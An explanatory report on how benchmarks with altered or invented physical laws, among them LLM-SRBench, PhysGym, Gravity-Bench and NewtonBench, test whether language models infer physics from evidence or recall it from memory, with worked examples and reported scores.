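# Altered and invented physical laws as tests of whether AI models can infer physics from evidence

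## Why physics tests can reward memory, and how altered laws are meant to help

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue any text it receives. Physicists now use LLMs in their work, and researchers measure the models' skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Most physics benchmarks use textbook laws, which are laws of real physics that appeared many times in a model's training. Newer tests, mostly from 2025 and 2026, use altered or invented laws. In one simulated world, gravity weakens with distance at an unfamiliar rate. In another, a steady push gives an object a steady speed instead of a steady acceleration. The model receives observations of the world in its prompt (its input text) or gathers them during the test, and has to work out how the world behaves without retraining. This report calls that skill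 in-context physical inference.

Researchers test models on invented physics because a correct answer about real physics may come from recall instead of inference, a problem called the memorisation confound. Suppose a model receives a table of planetary positions and reports that the planets feel an inverse-square force. It may have worked out the exponent from the table, or it may have met the word "planet" and repeated Newton. The answer is correct either way, and the examiner sees only the answer. Zhang (2026), in *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, treats this as a limit in principle. Accuracy cannot separate an understanding of physics from earlier exposure to similar problems, and a longer exam of the same kind would not remove the ambiguity.

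### One orbit, two exponents

A short calculation shows what a changed law can add. Let a planet circle a heavy star at radius $r$ and speed $v$, and let the star's pull per unit of the planet's mass be $k/r^n$, where $k$ is a constant and $n = 2$ in the real world. Circular motion requires an inward acceleration of $v^2/r$, so

$$\frac{v^2}{r} = \frac{k}{r^n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \sqrt{k}\, r^{(1-n)/2},$$

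$$T = \frac{2\pi r}{v} = \frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{k}}\, r^{(n+1)/2}.$$

With $n = 2$ the period $T$ grows as $r^{3/2}$, which is Kepler's third law. With $n = 1.5$ it grows as $r^{5/4}$. Taking the innermost orbit as the unit of both distance and time gives these periods:

| Radius | Period when n = 2 | Period when n = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 2.38 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.66 |

An examiner shows a model the first two rows of one column and asks for the third. In the real world, a model that remembers Kepler's third law answers 8, and so does a model that works from the two periods it has seen, so the examiner cannot tell them apart. In the altered world, the second model calculates that doubling the radius multiplied the period by 2.38, applies the same factor again and answers about 5.7. The model that relies on Kepler still answers 8. This is a clear example of a leak, in which a model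 uses the real law in an altered world without saying so. The specific wrong answer suggests that the model relied on the real law, because an arithmetic mistake would usually produce a different number.

The separation depends on the observations being good enough. If the two known orbits had radii of 1 and 1.1, the second period would be 1.154 under the real law and 1.127 under the altered one, a gap of about 2.4%. Timing errors of 5% would hide that gap. A model that then relied on its prior, meaning what it expected before it saw any observations, and answered $n = 2$ would be reasoning sensibly, and the test would be at fault. A hidden law is identifiable only when the available observations are enough to distinguish it from rival laws.

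More data of the same kind may never be enough to identify the law. Yuan and Liu (2026), in *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?*, compare an inverse-square attraction with a linear pull, like that of a spring, which grows with distance. They scale the two laws to agree at radius 1. An object that starts there with the right sideways speed traces the same circle at the same pace under both, so even an endless, noiseless recording of it cannot distinguish them. If the object is instead released from rest at radius 2, its initial inward acceleration is 1/4 under the first law and 2 under the second. After 0.4 units of time, its distance from the centre differs by about 0.14 between the two laws. If each reading has a typical error of 0.1, the best guess at the law is wrong about a quarter of the time after one release and about 2% of the time after nine. A second circular orbit at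 another radius would also distinguish the laws, because only under the linear pull ($n = -1$ in the formula above) is the period the same at every radius.

A model can therefore predict motion well without grasping the force behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planetary positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best matched its outputs. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's law. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. The same procedure did recover Newton's law when applied to a simple comparison method that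 received the true masses, positions and velocities. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) likens this gap to the difference between Kepler's curves, which predict where a planet will be, and Newton's laws, which give the mechanism behind its motion.

That transformer was trained only on orbits. Vafa and colleagues also ran a smaller trial on three general-purpose models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the true size of the force at ten of them, without labelling those values as forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining positions were poor. All three models had certainly encountered Newton's law in training, but a stored law helps only when a model recognises that it applies. A model can therefore fail a test of real physics despite having memorised the law, or pass it without inferring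 the law from the evidence.

### What there is to change

An altered law is a textbook law that has been deliberately changed; many papers call it a counterfactual law. The orbit example changes a force law, and the benchmark NewtonBench does the same on a larger scale with new exponents and operators. Changing a constant is easier but can leave the answer the same. In *Behavioral Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2025) double the gravitational constant and ask which lands first when an iron ball and a feather, each of one kilogram, fall 100 metres in a vacuum. They land together, as they would in our world, so a model can answer correctly by repeating the familiar fact about falling in a vacuum. Asking how long the fall takes would have been a better test, since on an otherwise unchanged Earth the answer would be about 3.2 seconds instead of 4.5. Comparing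 orbital periods has the same weakness, because $k$ cancels when one period is divided by another, and the outer planet's year is 8 times longer whatever the constant.

A conservation rule says that some total, such as momentum or energy, stays the same through every interaction. Changing one affects many situations at once. This is also why such rules interest researchers who study energy features, which are internal signals in a language model that track a system's energy. In *InPhyRe Discovers*, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025) built short synthetic videos of collisions that break conservation of momentum. In one type, a moving object hits a stationary object of equal mass and continues at the same velocity, whereas in a real elastic collision it would stop. Models that accept images watch several such clips, see the opening frame of a new one and choose the outcome from four options. The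 example clips improved predictions only when they agreed with the physics the models had already learned. This suggests that a strong prior overrode the evidence, though poor vision accounts for some of the failure, since the models also struggled with ordinary collisions and often ignored the visual part of the examples.

The equation of motion is more basic than any single force because it determines how all forces affect motion. Zhang replaces Newton's $F = ma$ with $F = mv$, so that force sets velocity. In that world, a thrown ball stops when it leaves the hand. Planets cannot orbit, because an object pulled towards a star would move straight at it. Almost every intuition a model has learned from mechanics then gives the wrong answer.

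All these changes start from a real law, so a model's memory of that law may still influence its answer. A procedure can instead generate a synthetic law from scratch, for instance by randomly drawing the coefficients of the equations that describe how a system changes over time. No textbook contains the resulting law, although a model may still bring general expectations to it, such as that physical quantities change smoothly.

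### Finding a hidden law and applying a stated one

An examiner can use the altered orbit to test either induction or deduction. To test induction, which is reasoning from cases to a rule, the examiner gives the periods at radii 1 and 2 and asks for the force law. To test deduction, which is reasoning from a rule to its consequences, the examiner states that gravity falls as $r^{-1.5}$ and asks for the period at radius 4. A model can do well at deduction without being able to discover anything. Many tests need both, since a model that has induced a law must still deduce what happens next. Zhang separates the stages because a single final score would not distinguish a model that finds the wrong rule from one that finds the right rule and miscalculates.

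The best-known precursor of these tests, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), took 11 kinds of task that language models handled well and changed the conditions, though none of the changes concerned physical laws. Two-digit addition moved from base 10 to bases such as 9, where the digits run only to 8 and 35 + 47 makes 83 instead of 82. Other tasks used a version of Python that counts list positions from one, or chess with the knights and bishops swapped. The prompt stated the new condition each time, so the models only had to deduce its consequences, not infer it from evidence. Four models of that period, including GPT-4, mostly did better than chance under the changed conditions but consistently worse than under the usual ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models relied at least partly on procedures tied to the familiar conditions.

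Two features of their design matter for physics. A model might fail in base 9 because it overlooked the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a comprehension check, a much easier question whose answer also depends on the new condition. For arithmetic, they asked for the next whole number after a given one. In base 9, the number after 28 is 30. A model that passes the check but still gets the sum wrong has at least recognized that it is working in base 9. Their inference also requires the two versions to be about equally hard, because if base 9 is harder for everyone, part of the drop in performance has nothing to do with memory. Tests with altered physical laws also need this difficulty calibration, which means knowing how hard an item is, and why, independently of the models that take the test.

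Wu and colleagues define their variants as departures from a task's default conditions, and they don't guarantee that the variants are absent from training data. Base-9 addition, for example, appears in published text. Their method measures how far a skill depends on the usual conditions. A test can support the claim that a model has inferred an unknown law only if it also keeps that law hidden from the model.

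### Formulas, agents and experiments

Researchers used programs to search for hidden laws long before they used language models. Symbolic regression looks for a formula that reproduces one column in a table of numbers from the others. Udrescu and Tegmark (2019), in *AI Feynman*, cite Kepler as an early practitioner, who took four years and about 40 failed attempts to find that the orbit of Mars is an ellipse. Their program tries polynomials and short formulas directly, and uses physical units, symmetries and a neural network to break hard problems into easier ones. They tested it on 100 equations from the *Feynman Lectures on Physics*, each given as a table of 100,000 rows. It recovered all 100, including Newton's law of gravitation, one of the longer cases, with nine input variables. The best earlier software recovered 71. On 20 harder equations, the program raised the success rate from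 15% to 90%.

Textbook equations were a fair choice in 2019. The program assumes that laws of physics tend to be simple and symmetrical, but it trains its neural network from scratch on each table and was never trained on Feynman's text. A language model has probably seen every one of those equations in training, often with the same letters for the variables, so the same test mixes search with recall.

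Udrescu and Tegmark also set a strict standard for success. A formula counts as correct if its difference from the true formula simplifies to zero, so $u + v$ and $v + u$ count as the same answer. Newer tests use related rules to compute symbolic accuracy, the share of tasks in which the submitted formula has the same mathematical form as the hidden law. The other common measure is prediction error, which is how far a submitted law's predictions are from the true values on cases the model has not seen. The two measures can disagree. For example, between radii 1 and 1.1, an inverse-square formula with an adjusted constant stays within about 2.5% of a true $r^{-1.5}$ force, even though it has the wrong form.

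Many of the newer tests replace the search program with an LLM agent, a language model that chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses again. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the agent can run code on the data collected so far or, in the invented worlds, send an experiment to a hidden simulator. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann and Smith, 2026) lets the agent propose several rounds of experiments in worlds with unfamiliar forces before it submits a law.

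A score measures different things depending on whether the examiner supplies the data or the agent chooses its own experiments. With supplied data, every model works from the same evidence, and the examiner can check in advance that it is sufficient. An agent that chooses its own experiments also has to notice what evidence it is missing. In Yuan and Liu's example, an agent that only records the circular orbit cannot learn the law, however well it analyses the recordings, but it would soon learn the law if it released the object from rest. An agent that never tries this fails because it chose the wrong experiments, and the examiner cannot tell that from its final formula alone.

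### Why the need has grown

For some years, models scored so low on hard physics benchmarks that whether they relied on memory seemed a secondary question. *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presented a set of research-level problems in September 2025, and the best base model averaged 5.7%. By 2026 the leading models scored higher on these problems, but still far below full marks.

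Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), a team centred at Yale University, then examined the marking. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, they asked physicists to review questions in their own subfields from six benchmarks and trace each apparent error to its source. They attributed 194 of the 308 apparent errors to a faulty question or reference answer, 95 to the automatic grader and only 19 to the model. In one case the grader gave no credit for a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is the same quantity.

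OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored much higher after the corrections. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions, its average rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. On CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of condensed matter, it rose from 61.0% to 87.2%, and on CritPt from 32.3% to 87.5%. The before and after scores are not exactly comparable because the team dropped some questions and repaired others; the CritPt figures cover 70 problems before the review and 54 after it. But on 56 CritPt problems whose wording was unchanged, the model already reached 82.6% once the reviewers had derived their own solutions and replaced the grading, so dropping hard questions cannot explain most of the rise.

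Scores this close to the maximum leave little room to rank models, and they raise the question of how the models reach their answers. Three of the six benchmarks draw on public exercises and examinations, which Ansari and colleagues say may have entered the training data. Questions newly written by experts are less likely to be in training data, but they still concern real physics, so models can draw on known results. In one error that remained after the review, three of four attempts carried over a minus sign from a published paper about a related but different quantity. The sign was correct in that paper, and the copying was detectable only because the two quantities differed. Altered laws are meant to expose this kind of copying by deliberately creating cases where known results don't apply.

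They also help prevent errors in answer keys. A program that simulates a world can compute the right answer from the law that generated the observations, so nobody has to work out a solution by hand. But the question can still be badly posed. If the observations fit two laws, as they do for the circular orbit, a computed key will mark a defensible answer wrong, as the faulty reference solutions did.

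## The first designs: rewritten equations, hidden variable names and changed gravity

Three benchmarks that appeared between January and July 2025 are designed to keep models from answering physics questions from memory. LLM-SRBench rearranges known equations or adds invented terms to them. PhysGym keeps the real laws but hides the words that would help a model recognise them. Gravity-Bench simulates pairs of orbiting stars, some under a changed law of gravity, and limits how often an agent may observe them. The original studies used models from early 2025 or before, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

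### Known equations in unfamiliar forms

In *LLM-SRBench*, Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) found signs that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had memorised Udrescu and Tegmark's 100 Feynman equations. Its error dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests it recognised the equations instead of working towards them. The team's replacement test has 239 problems in two parts.

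LSR-Transform, with 111 problems, turns one of an equation's inputs into the quantity to be found. One of the Feynman equations gives the average energy $E$ stored in an oscillator of mass $m$ that an outside force drives at frequency $\omega$, where $\omega_0$ is the oscillator's natural frequency and $x$ its amplitude. The benchmark item asks for the mass instead:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{4}\, m\,(\omega^2 + \omega_0^2)\,x^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad m = \frac{4E}{(\omega^2 + \omega_0^2)\,x^2}.$$

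The solver receives a short description of the problem, the names and meanings of the variables, and a table of values. The physics is unchanged. Shojaee and colleagues generated 471 rearrangements, then dropped 53 that algebra software could not solve and 307 that were too long compared with the original equations. Dropping the long ones helps calibrate difficulty. Solvers did worse on rearranged equations than on originals of the same length, so length alone cannot explain the gap. The team also excluded problems that Llama-3.1-8B could solve without seeing any data.

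LSR-Synth, with 128 problems from physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, changes the laws themselves. The language model GPT-4o proposed standard terms and invented ones for each kind of system. The team combined them, checked that a computer could solve the resulting equations, had GPT-4o judge their novelty, and asked two experts whether they were plausible. One physics item gives the acceleration of a driven oscillator at position $x$ and time $t$ as

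$$a = F_0 \sin t \;-\; \omega_0^2 x \;-\; \omega_0^2 x\, e^{-|x|}.$$

The first two terms describe a periodic push and an ordinary spring, and the last is the invented one. Near the centre, $e^{-|x|}$ is close to 1, so the total pull is about $2\omega_0^2 x$. Far from the centre, the invented term fades and the pull is about $\omega_0^2 x$. The spring is therefore almost twice as stiff for small movements as for large ones. A model can recall the ordinary terms but has to infer the last one from the data. If the recorded movements are all small, an ordinary spring with twice the stiffness fits nearly as well, so a model can identify the law only if the data include wide swings.

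Despite their name, the LSR-Synth equations are altered laws rather than synthetic ones, because they build on textbook terms. They also use few invented terms. The 36 chemistry equations share just seven, including $\sin(\log(A+1))$, where $A$ is a concentration. A model that had learned this list from the published benchmark could try each term in turn.

GPT-4o scores symbolic accuracy by comparing the submitted formula with the hidden one after constants are removed. Any constant multiple of $E/((\omega^2+\omega_0^2)x^2)$ would therefore count as correct for the oscillator's mass. GPT-4o agreed with human judges on 94.6% of 130 sampled problems. A separate numerical measure counts a problem as solved only if every test prediction falls within 10% of the true value.

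Shojaee and colleagues tested several search methods, allowing each up to 1,000 calls to a language model per problem. LLM-SR did best on LSR-Transform. In this method, the language model writes candidate formulas as short programs and a numerical routine fits their constants. With GPT-4o-mini, it found the right form for 31.5% of the problems. The best scores on LSR-Synth were 28.1% in materials science, 25.3% in biology, 11.1% in chemistry and 9.9% in physics.

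Numerical scores were often far higher than symbolic accuracy. In materials science, LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini met the 10% standard on 88.3% of problems but found the right form for only 20.2%, so most of its accurate formulas approximated the law without having its form. Finding the right form still matters, because solvers with higher symbolic accuracy also tended to predict better outside the range of the data they were given.

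### What models can answer without the data

A simple way to check for memorisation is to withhold the table of values. If a model can still give the formula, the problem does not require inference from evidence. Shojaee and colleagues ran this check on LSR-Transform with three models, which scored between 2.1% and 7.2%. They concluded that prior knowledge was not enough to solve the problems.

That conclusion did not hold for stronger models. Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025) repeated the check in *NewtonBench* with five newer models, which scored between 28.8% and 35.1%. The best, GPT-4.1, gave the right formula for 39 of the 111 problems without seeing any numbers. In the paper's printed answer to the oscillator problem, o4-mini wrote down the kinetic and potential energy of an oscillator and averaged them over one period. Since $\sin^2$ and $\cos^2$ each average one half, this produced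 the factor of one quarter, and o4-mini then solved for $m$.

This answer combines recall of the textbook law with the algebra that the benchmark's designers had counted on to disguise it. The designers' filter could not prevent this because it removed only problems that an early 8-billion-parameter model could answer. Rearranging an equation stops a model from using a memorized law only if the model cannot undo the rearrangement. NewtonBench changes the laws themselves, and all three models that Zheng and colleagues tested on it without data scored zero.

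PySR, a symbolic regression program, works from the numbers alone, without descriptions or any knowledge of physics. Shojaee and colleagues measured its symbolic accuracy on LSR-Transform at 8.1%. *Think like a Scientist* (2026) gave it many search steps and a long list of permitted operators, and it scored 37.8%. The same study introduced KeplerAgent, a language-model agent for finding equations, which scored 42.3% when the researchers kept the best-fitting of three attempts at each problem.

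| Solver | Sees the description | Sees the data | Symbolic accuracy on LSR-Transform |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | No | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | No | 35.1% |
| PySR, in Shojaee and colleagues | No | Yes | 8.1% |
| PySR, in *Think like a Scientist* | No | Yes | 37.8% |
| LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini | Yes | Yes | 31.5% |
| KeplerAgent with GPT-4o-mini, best of three | Yes | Yes | 42.3% |

A solver can therefore reach about 35% with no evidence, or with no knowledge of physics. When a solver that has both scores about the same, it is impossible to tell from the score which one it relied on.

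The figures come from different studies, so gaps of a few points mean little, and the choice of judge may matter a lot. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) used GPT-5 as the judge on LLM-SRBench and added an instruction because the judge had been changing the constants in the true equations. All the methods compared in that study had symbolic accuracy below 10%.

Much of the later work on LLM-SRBench has tried to improve search methods for small models. *A-SR* (August 2026) and *L2G-SR* (October 2026) both use models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and report gains in numerical accuracy. *RISR* (October 2026) used a 30-billion-parameter coding model on LSR-Synth. With that model, the older LLM-SR method matched the data to within 1% on 35.9% of problems, but to within 0.1% on only 14.5%. The correct formula with well-fitted constants should pass both standards, so more than half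 of the successes at 1% were probably approximations. These results don't show how the leading models of late 2026 would do.

### The same law with fewer words

The description of the oscillator problem names every quantity, which makes the law easy to recall. Chen, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *PhysGym*, measured how much such words help. They took 97 problems from PHYBench, a collection of physics problems with worked solutions, and turned each answer into a small simulator. An agent chooses values for the input variables and receives the output, up to 100 times. It may also have one formula checked along the way. The law is always the real one, but the agent learns less about it at each successive level:

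| Level | What the agent sees | Gemini 2.5 Flash | o4-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full problem text, meanings of variables, usual symbols | 66.0% | 62.9% | 22.7% |
| 2 | Meanings of variables, usual symbols | 49.5% | 41.2% | 20.6% |
| 3 | Usual symbols only | 36.1% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| 4 | Anonymous labels such as var_1 | 30.9% | 27.8% | 12.4% |

Each score is the share of problems for which the agent found a formula equivalent to the true one, according to algebra software or a language-model judge.

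The law and the simulator stay the same at every level, so the drop in score between two levels measures how much the removed information had helped. Removing the problem text lowered o4-mini's score by about 22 percentage points, removing the meanings of the variables by 9 and removing the familiar symbols by 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini each solved 34 fewer problems at level 4 than at level 1. Both also ran more experiments when they had less text. In its successful runs, o4-mini averaged 7 experiments at level 1 and 20 at level 4. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to compare with the other two because it ran without extended reasoning and could write only a tenth as much text.

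These drops do not measure memorisation alone. At level 1 the agent reads a complete exam question, from which a competent physicist could derive the formula without any experiments. The text can also help an agent choose the right experiments, as one of the problems shows. Light with total energy $E$ strikes a mirror of mass $m$ that is already moving at a fraction $\beta_0$ of the speed of light $c$. The agent has to find the mirror's final speed $\beta_1$, again as a fraction of $c$:

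$$\beta_1 = \frac{D^2 - 1}{D^2 + 1}, \qquad D = \sqrt{\frac{1+\beta_0}{1-\beta_0}} + \frac{2E}{mc^2}.$$

If $E$ is tiny compared with $mc^2$, the last term vanishes and the formula reduces to $\beta_1 = \beta_0$. For a one-kilogram mirror, $mc^2$ is about $9 \times 10^{16}$ joules, so a flash of a million joules changes $D$ by only about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. At level 2, Gemini chose energies far too small, saw no change in speed and kept returning to the hypothesis $\beta_1 = \beta_0$. All the models solved this problem only at level 1. Without the problem text, Gemini didn't run the experiment that would have revealed the law, which is a different failure from being unable to recall an answer.

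Models sometimes seemed to do worse when given more information. In one problem, a charged ball on a spring slides inside a rotating tube, and the agent must find the rotation speed $\omega$ at which the ball settles at a given point. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini solved it only at levels 3 and 4. Chen and colleagues argue that knowing what the symbols meant made models explore too narrowly. They show one set of experiments in which every value of Coulomb's constant $k$ was close to the real one.

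The answers they quote from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro suggest another explanation. The true formula is

$$\omega = 4\sqrt{\frac{13}{23}}\,\sqrt{\frac{kqQ}{mL^3}} \approx 3.0072\,\sqrt{\frac{kqQ}{mL^3}},$$

where $q$ and $Q$ are the charges, $m$ is the ball's mass and $L$ is a length. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a leading constant of 3 at level 1 and 3.0072 at level 2. It had found how $\omega$ depends on all five quantities and missed only the exact fraction, and its second answer was correct to four decimal places. LLM-SRBench's scoring rule, which ignores constants, would have accepted both. This case is therefore weak evidence that prior knowledge misled the model. It also shows that a low PhysGym score can reflect trouble with exact constants as well as with the form of a law.

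Comparing the two Gemini models gives better evidence of how much models relied on the text. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly outperformed Gemini 2.5 Flash at levels 1 and 2, but the two did about equally well at levels 3 and 4, so Pro's advantage came from using physical descriptions rather than finding patterns in unlabelled numbers. On problems with ten or more variables, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini succeeded only when they had the full text.

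Even at level 4, a model can benefit from having learned the law. If an anonymous output falls to a quarter whenever var_2 doubles, a model trained on many inverse-square laws can make a good first guess. Hiding the names makes a textbook law harder to recognise, but the remembered version remains correct unless the law itself is changed.

### Two stars and a limited number of observations

*Gravity-Bench-v1* (Koblischke, Jang and colleagues, 2025) gives an agent a question about two simulated orbiting stars, and some of its simulations change the physical law. Its 50 tasks and 16 simulations combine into 206 test cases. The agent can request the stars' positions at times of its choice, up to ten at once and 100 in total, and analyse them with Python code. The positions contain no measurement error.

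Most of the cases use ordinary gravity. In one task, the agent has to find a star's highest speed. On an elongated orbit, the star moves fastest during a brief period around its closest approach to the other star, so 100 evenly spaced observations give an answer about 20% off. A better method is to observe the whole orbit sparsely and then concentrate on the fastest part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did this in one run with 40 observations and came within 2% of the true speed. In another run on the same task, it lost track of when the star had moved fastest, and its answer was off by 45%.

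An answer counts as correct if its error is below a limit that depends on how hard the quantity is to measure with 100 evenly spaced observations. The limit is 5% for an orbital period and 20% for the highest speed. The team also ran a version in which the agent received the complete table of positions and had to come within 5% on every numerical task.

| Model | Up to 100 observations | Complete table |
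|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.5% | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.5% | 36.1% |

Scores were lower when observations were limited, even though the error limits were looser. Agents usually had observations left, and tended to stop once they had a plausible answer. On average, o4-mini used 33 of its 100 observations and GPT-4o used 12. Some agents also guessed what they should have measured. When the answer depended on the stars' masses, about a third of GPT-4o's wrong solutions assumed values for them. These results mostly concern planning and data analysis under Newton's law, where an agent can save work by recalling results such as Kepler's third law. *MaD Physics* (2026) later extended this kind of test to three areas of physics and made agents weigh the cost of an observation against its quality.

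Six scenarios depart from ordinary gravitational motion. Three add a drag force proportional to each star's speed, and the agent has to work out the strength of the drag from the shrinking orbit. Mechanics courses commonly teach this kind of drag, but applying it to a pair of stars is unusual.

The other three scenarios change gravity itself. The force falls with distance $r$ as $r^{-(2+\alpha)}$, and the agent has to find $\alpha$, which is zero in Newton's law. It can estimate a star's acceleration $a$ from successive positions and use

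$$\log a = \text{constant} - (2+\alpha)\log r,$$

so that the slope of a straight line through the points gives the exponent. The difficulty is that the change is small. If $\alpha = 0.03$, doubling the distance divides the acceleration by about 4.08 instead of 4, a difference of 2%. With 100 evenly spaced observations, the reference method's error in $\alpha$ was more than 1,000%. An expert who planned 70 observations carefully came within 1.7%.

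Koblischke and colleagues therefore accept an error of up to 70% in $\alpha$, which in this example means any value from 0.009 to 0.051. This is less generous than it sounds, because a model can't pass by answering 2 from memory, as it could if they asked for the whole exponent with the same tolerance.

With the complete table, o4-mini estimated the exponent correctly in multiple runs on every changed-gravity task, but it did not solve the altered cases consistently with limited observations. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably solved one changed-gravity task, and GPT-4o mini solved one in a single run out of three. Koblischke and colleagues see o4-mini's success as a sign that it can generalise to unfamiliar physics, though they call for more tests.

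The wording of the question limits what that success can show. The prompt states that an alternative law of gravitation applies and gives its formula except for the value of $\alpha$, so the agent only has to measure that number. It does not have to notice that Newton's law fails or search for another form, and after such a warning it is unlikely to use the real law by accident.

Wiemann and Smith make a similar criticism of both interactive benchmarks. PhysGym gives the agent a list of variables it can control and asks for a formula that connects them, and in Gravity-Bench the relevant quantities are obviously the positions of two bodies. A scientist studying an unfamiliar system often has to find out first which quantities matter and whether something unseen is affecting them.

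## Textbook laws with changed exponents and operators: NewtonBench

Zheng and colleagues released NewtonBench in October 2025. It requires an agent to find a whole formula, whereas Gravity-Bench gives the agent an altered formula and requires only one missing number. To build NewtonBench, Zheng and colleagues took 12 textbook laws, changed the exponents and operators, and placed each altered law inside a simulated experiment that the agent can run.

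Zheng and colleagues designed NewtonBench to meet three goals for a test of law discovery: the laws should resemble real physics, there should be many problems, and models shouldn't be able to pass from memory. They think every earlier approach misses one of these goals. Obscure real laws are relevant and hard to recall, but the existing collections contain only four or five problems each. Rearranged textbook laws, as in LSR-Transform, are plentiful, but strong models can answer from memory. Equations assembled from invented terms are plentiful and new but don't correspond to anything in nature. Zheng and colleagues claim that altering real laws meets all three goals.

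### From a textbook law to an altered one

The procedure treats a formula as an expression tree, a diagram of the order in which a computer evaluates it. The branches end in variables and numbers, and each fork is an operation on whatever is below it. In Newton's law, $F = G m_1 m_2 / r^2$, the top fork is a division. One branch below it holds the product of $G$ and the two masses, and the other holds a power with base $r$ and exponent 2. A mutation replaces an operator, such as × with +, or changes a number, such as an exponent.

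One or two mutations turn a textbook law into an "easy" law. One or two more make it "medium", and another one or two make it "hard". One of the three gravity sequences is:

$$G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2} \;\rightarrow\; G'\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^{1.5}} \;\rightarrow\; G'\,\frac{(m_1 m_2)^2}{r^{1.5}} \;\rightarrow\; G'\,\frac{(m_1 + m_2)^2}{r^{1.5}}$$

The first step changes the exponent of the distance, the second squares the product of the masses, and the third replaces that product with a sum. Starting from two equal masses, the four laws respond differently to simple changes in the experiment:

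| Change | Textbook | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double one mass | force × 2 | × 2 | × 4 | × 2.25 |
| Double both masses | × 4 | × 4 | × 16 | × 4 |
| Double the distance | ÷ 4 | ÷ 2.83 | ÷ 2.83 | ÷ 2.83 |

An agent that always doubled both masses together could not tell the hard law from the easy one. It has to vary them separately.

Each mutation also makes the units inconsistent. In the real law, $G$ has units of N·m²/kg², so the metres and kilograms cancel and the force is in newtons. With $r^{1.5}$ in the denominator, the same $G$ would give N·m^0.5 instead. Zheng and colleagues therefore give the new constant $G'$ units of N·m^1.5/kg² in the easy and hard laws and N·m^1.5/kg⁴ in the medium one. Every law in the benchmark needs at least one constant whose units can change to compensate. This adjustment guarantees only that both sides of the equation have the same units,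 and the law may still be physically strange.

Three team members with Physics Olympiad backgrounds made three such sequences for each of the 12 laws, which gives 108 altered laws. The originals range from Hooke's law for springs to the Bose–Einstein distribution, which gives the average number of photons at a given frequency and temperature. The rules forbid adding new variables or undoing an earlier mutation, and require each mutation to make the formula more complex. The published list doesn't always follow the last rule. For example, one of the easy gravity laws, $G' m_1/r^2$, drops the second mass.

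### Finding the law through an experiment

Each altered law appears in three settings, for a total of 324 tasks. In the direct setting, the agent chooses the inputs and receives the law's output. In the "simple" and "complex" systems, the output passes through other equations before the agent sees a measurement. The prompt includes these helper equations, so the agent can work backwards from the measurement.

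Their worked example is the speed of sound in a gas. The agent sets the gas's temperature $T$, its molar mass $M$, a property called the adiabatic index $\gamma$, and the distance $d$ to a wall. It receives only the time $t$ that an echo takes to return:

$$v = f_{\text{hidden}}(\gamma, T, M), \qquad t = \frac{2d}{v}.$$

The second equation is known, so the agent can calculate $v = 2d/t$ and study how that speed depends on the gas. In the real world, $v$ grows as the square root of the temperature $T$, so doubling $T$ divides the echo time by 1.41. In one easy law, $v$ is proportional to $T$, so the same change halves the echo time. The complex systems have an average of 2.4 helper equations, compared with 1.75 in the simple ones.

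The agent gets up to ten rounds of experiments with at most 20 measurements in each. Zheng and colleagues prove that a finite number of noise-free measurements is enough to solve every task, but the proof assumes that some finite set of measurements can distinguish the candidate laws. This assumption is already most of what it means for a law to be identifiable. The proof also doesn't show that the 200 measurements available to the agent are enough.

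The team tells the agent in the prompt that it is in a simulated universe whose laws may differ from ours in their constants, the way each factor enters, or their form. The agent also learns which law it is looking for and what every input means. In a gravity task, for instance, it knows that it needs the force between two masses as a function of those masses and their distance. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (2026), a later study that uses NewtonBench as its physics component, also describes it as a setting in which the relevant variables are already known. The agent can therefore start from a textbook formula, though it has been warned that the formula may be wrong. Unlike in Gravity-Bench, it doesn't know what has changed.

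### How the scoring works

As in LLM-SRBench, a language model judges symbolic accuracy. The judge used in the main experiments agreed with human experts on 98.3% of 120 test pairs. It ignores the values of constants but is strict about exponents, so $r^{2.02}$ does not count as $r^2$. Because constants are ignored, a useful alteration has to change the law's form. If the only change to gravity were a doubled $G$, a model could be marked correct just by recalling Newton's formula.

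The other measure is a prediction error on up to 5,000 new cases. With $y_i$ as the true values and $\hat{y}_i$ as the predictions, it is the root mean squared logarithmic error,

$$\text{RMSLE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(\log(\hat{y}_i + 1) - \log(y_i + 1)\bigr)^2}.$$

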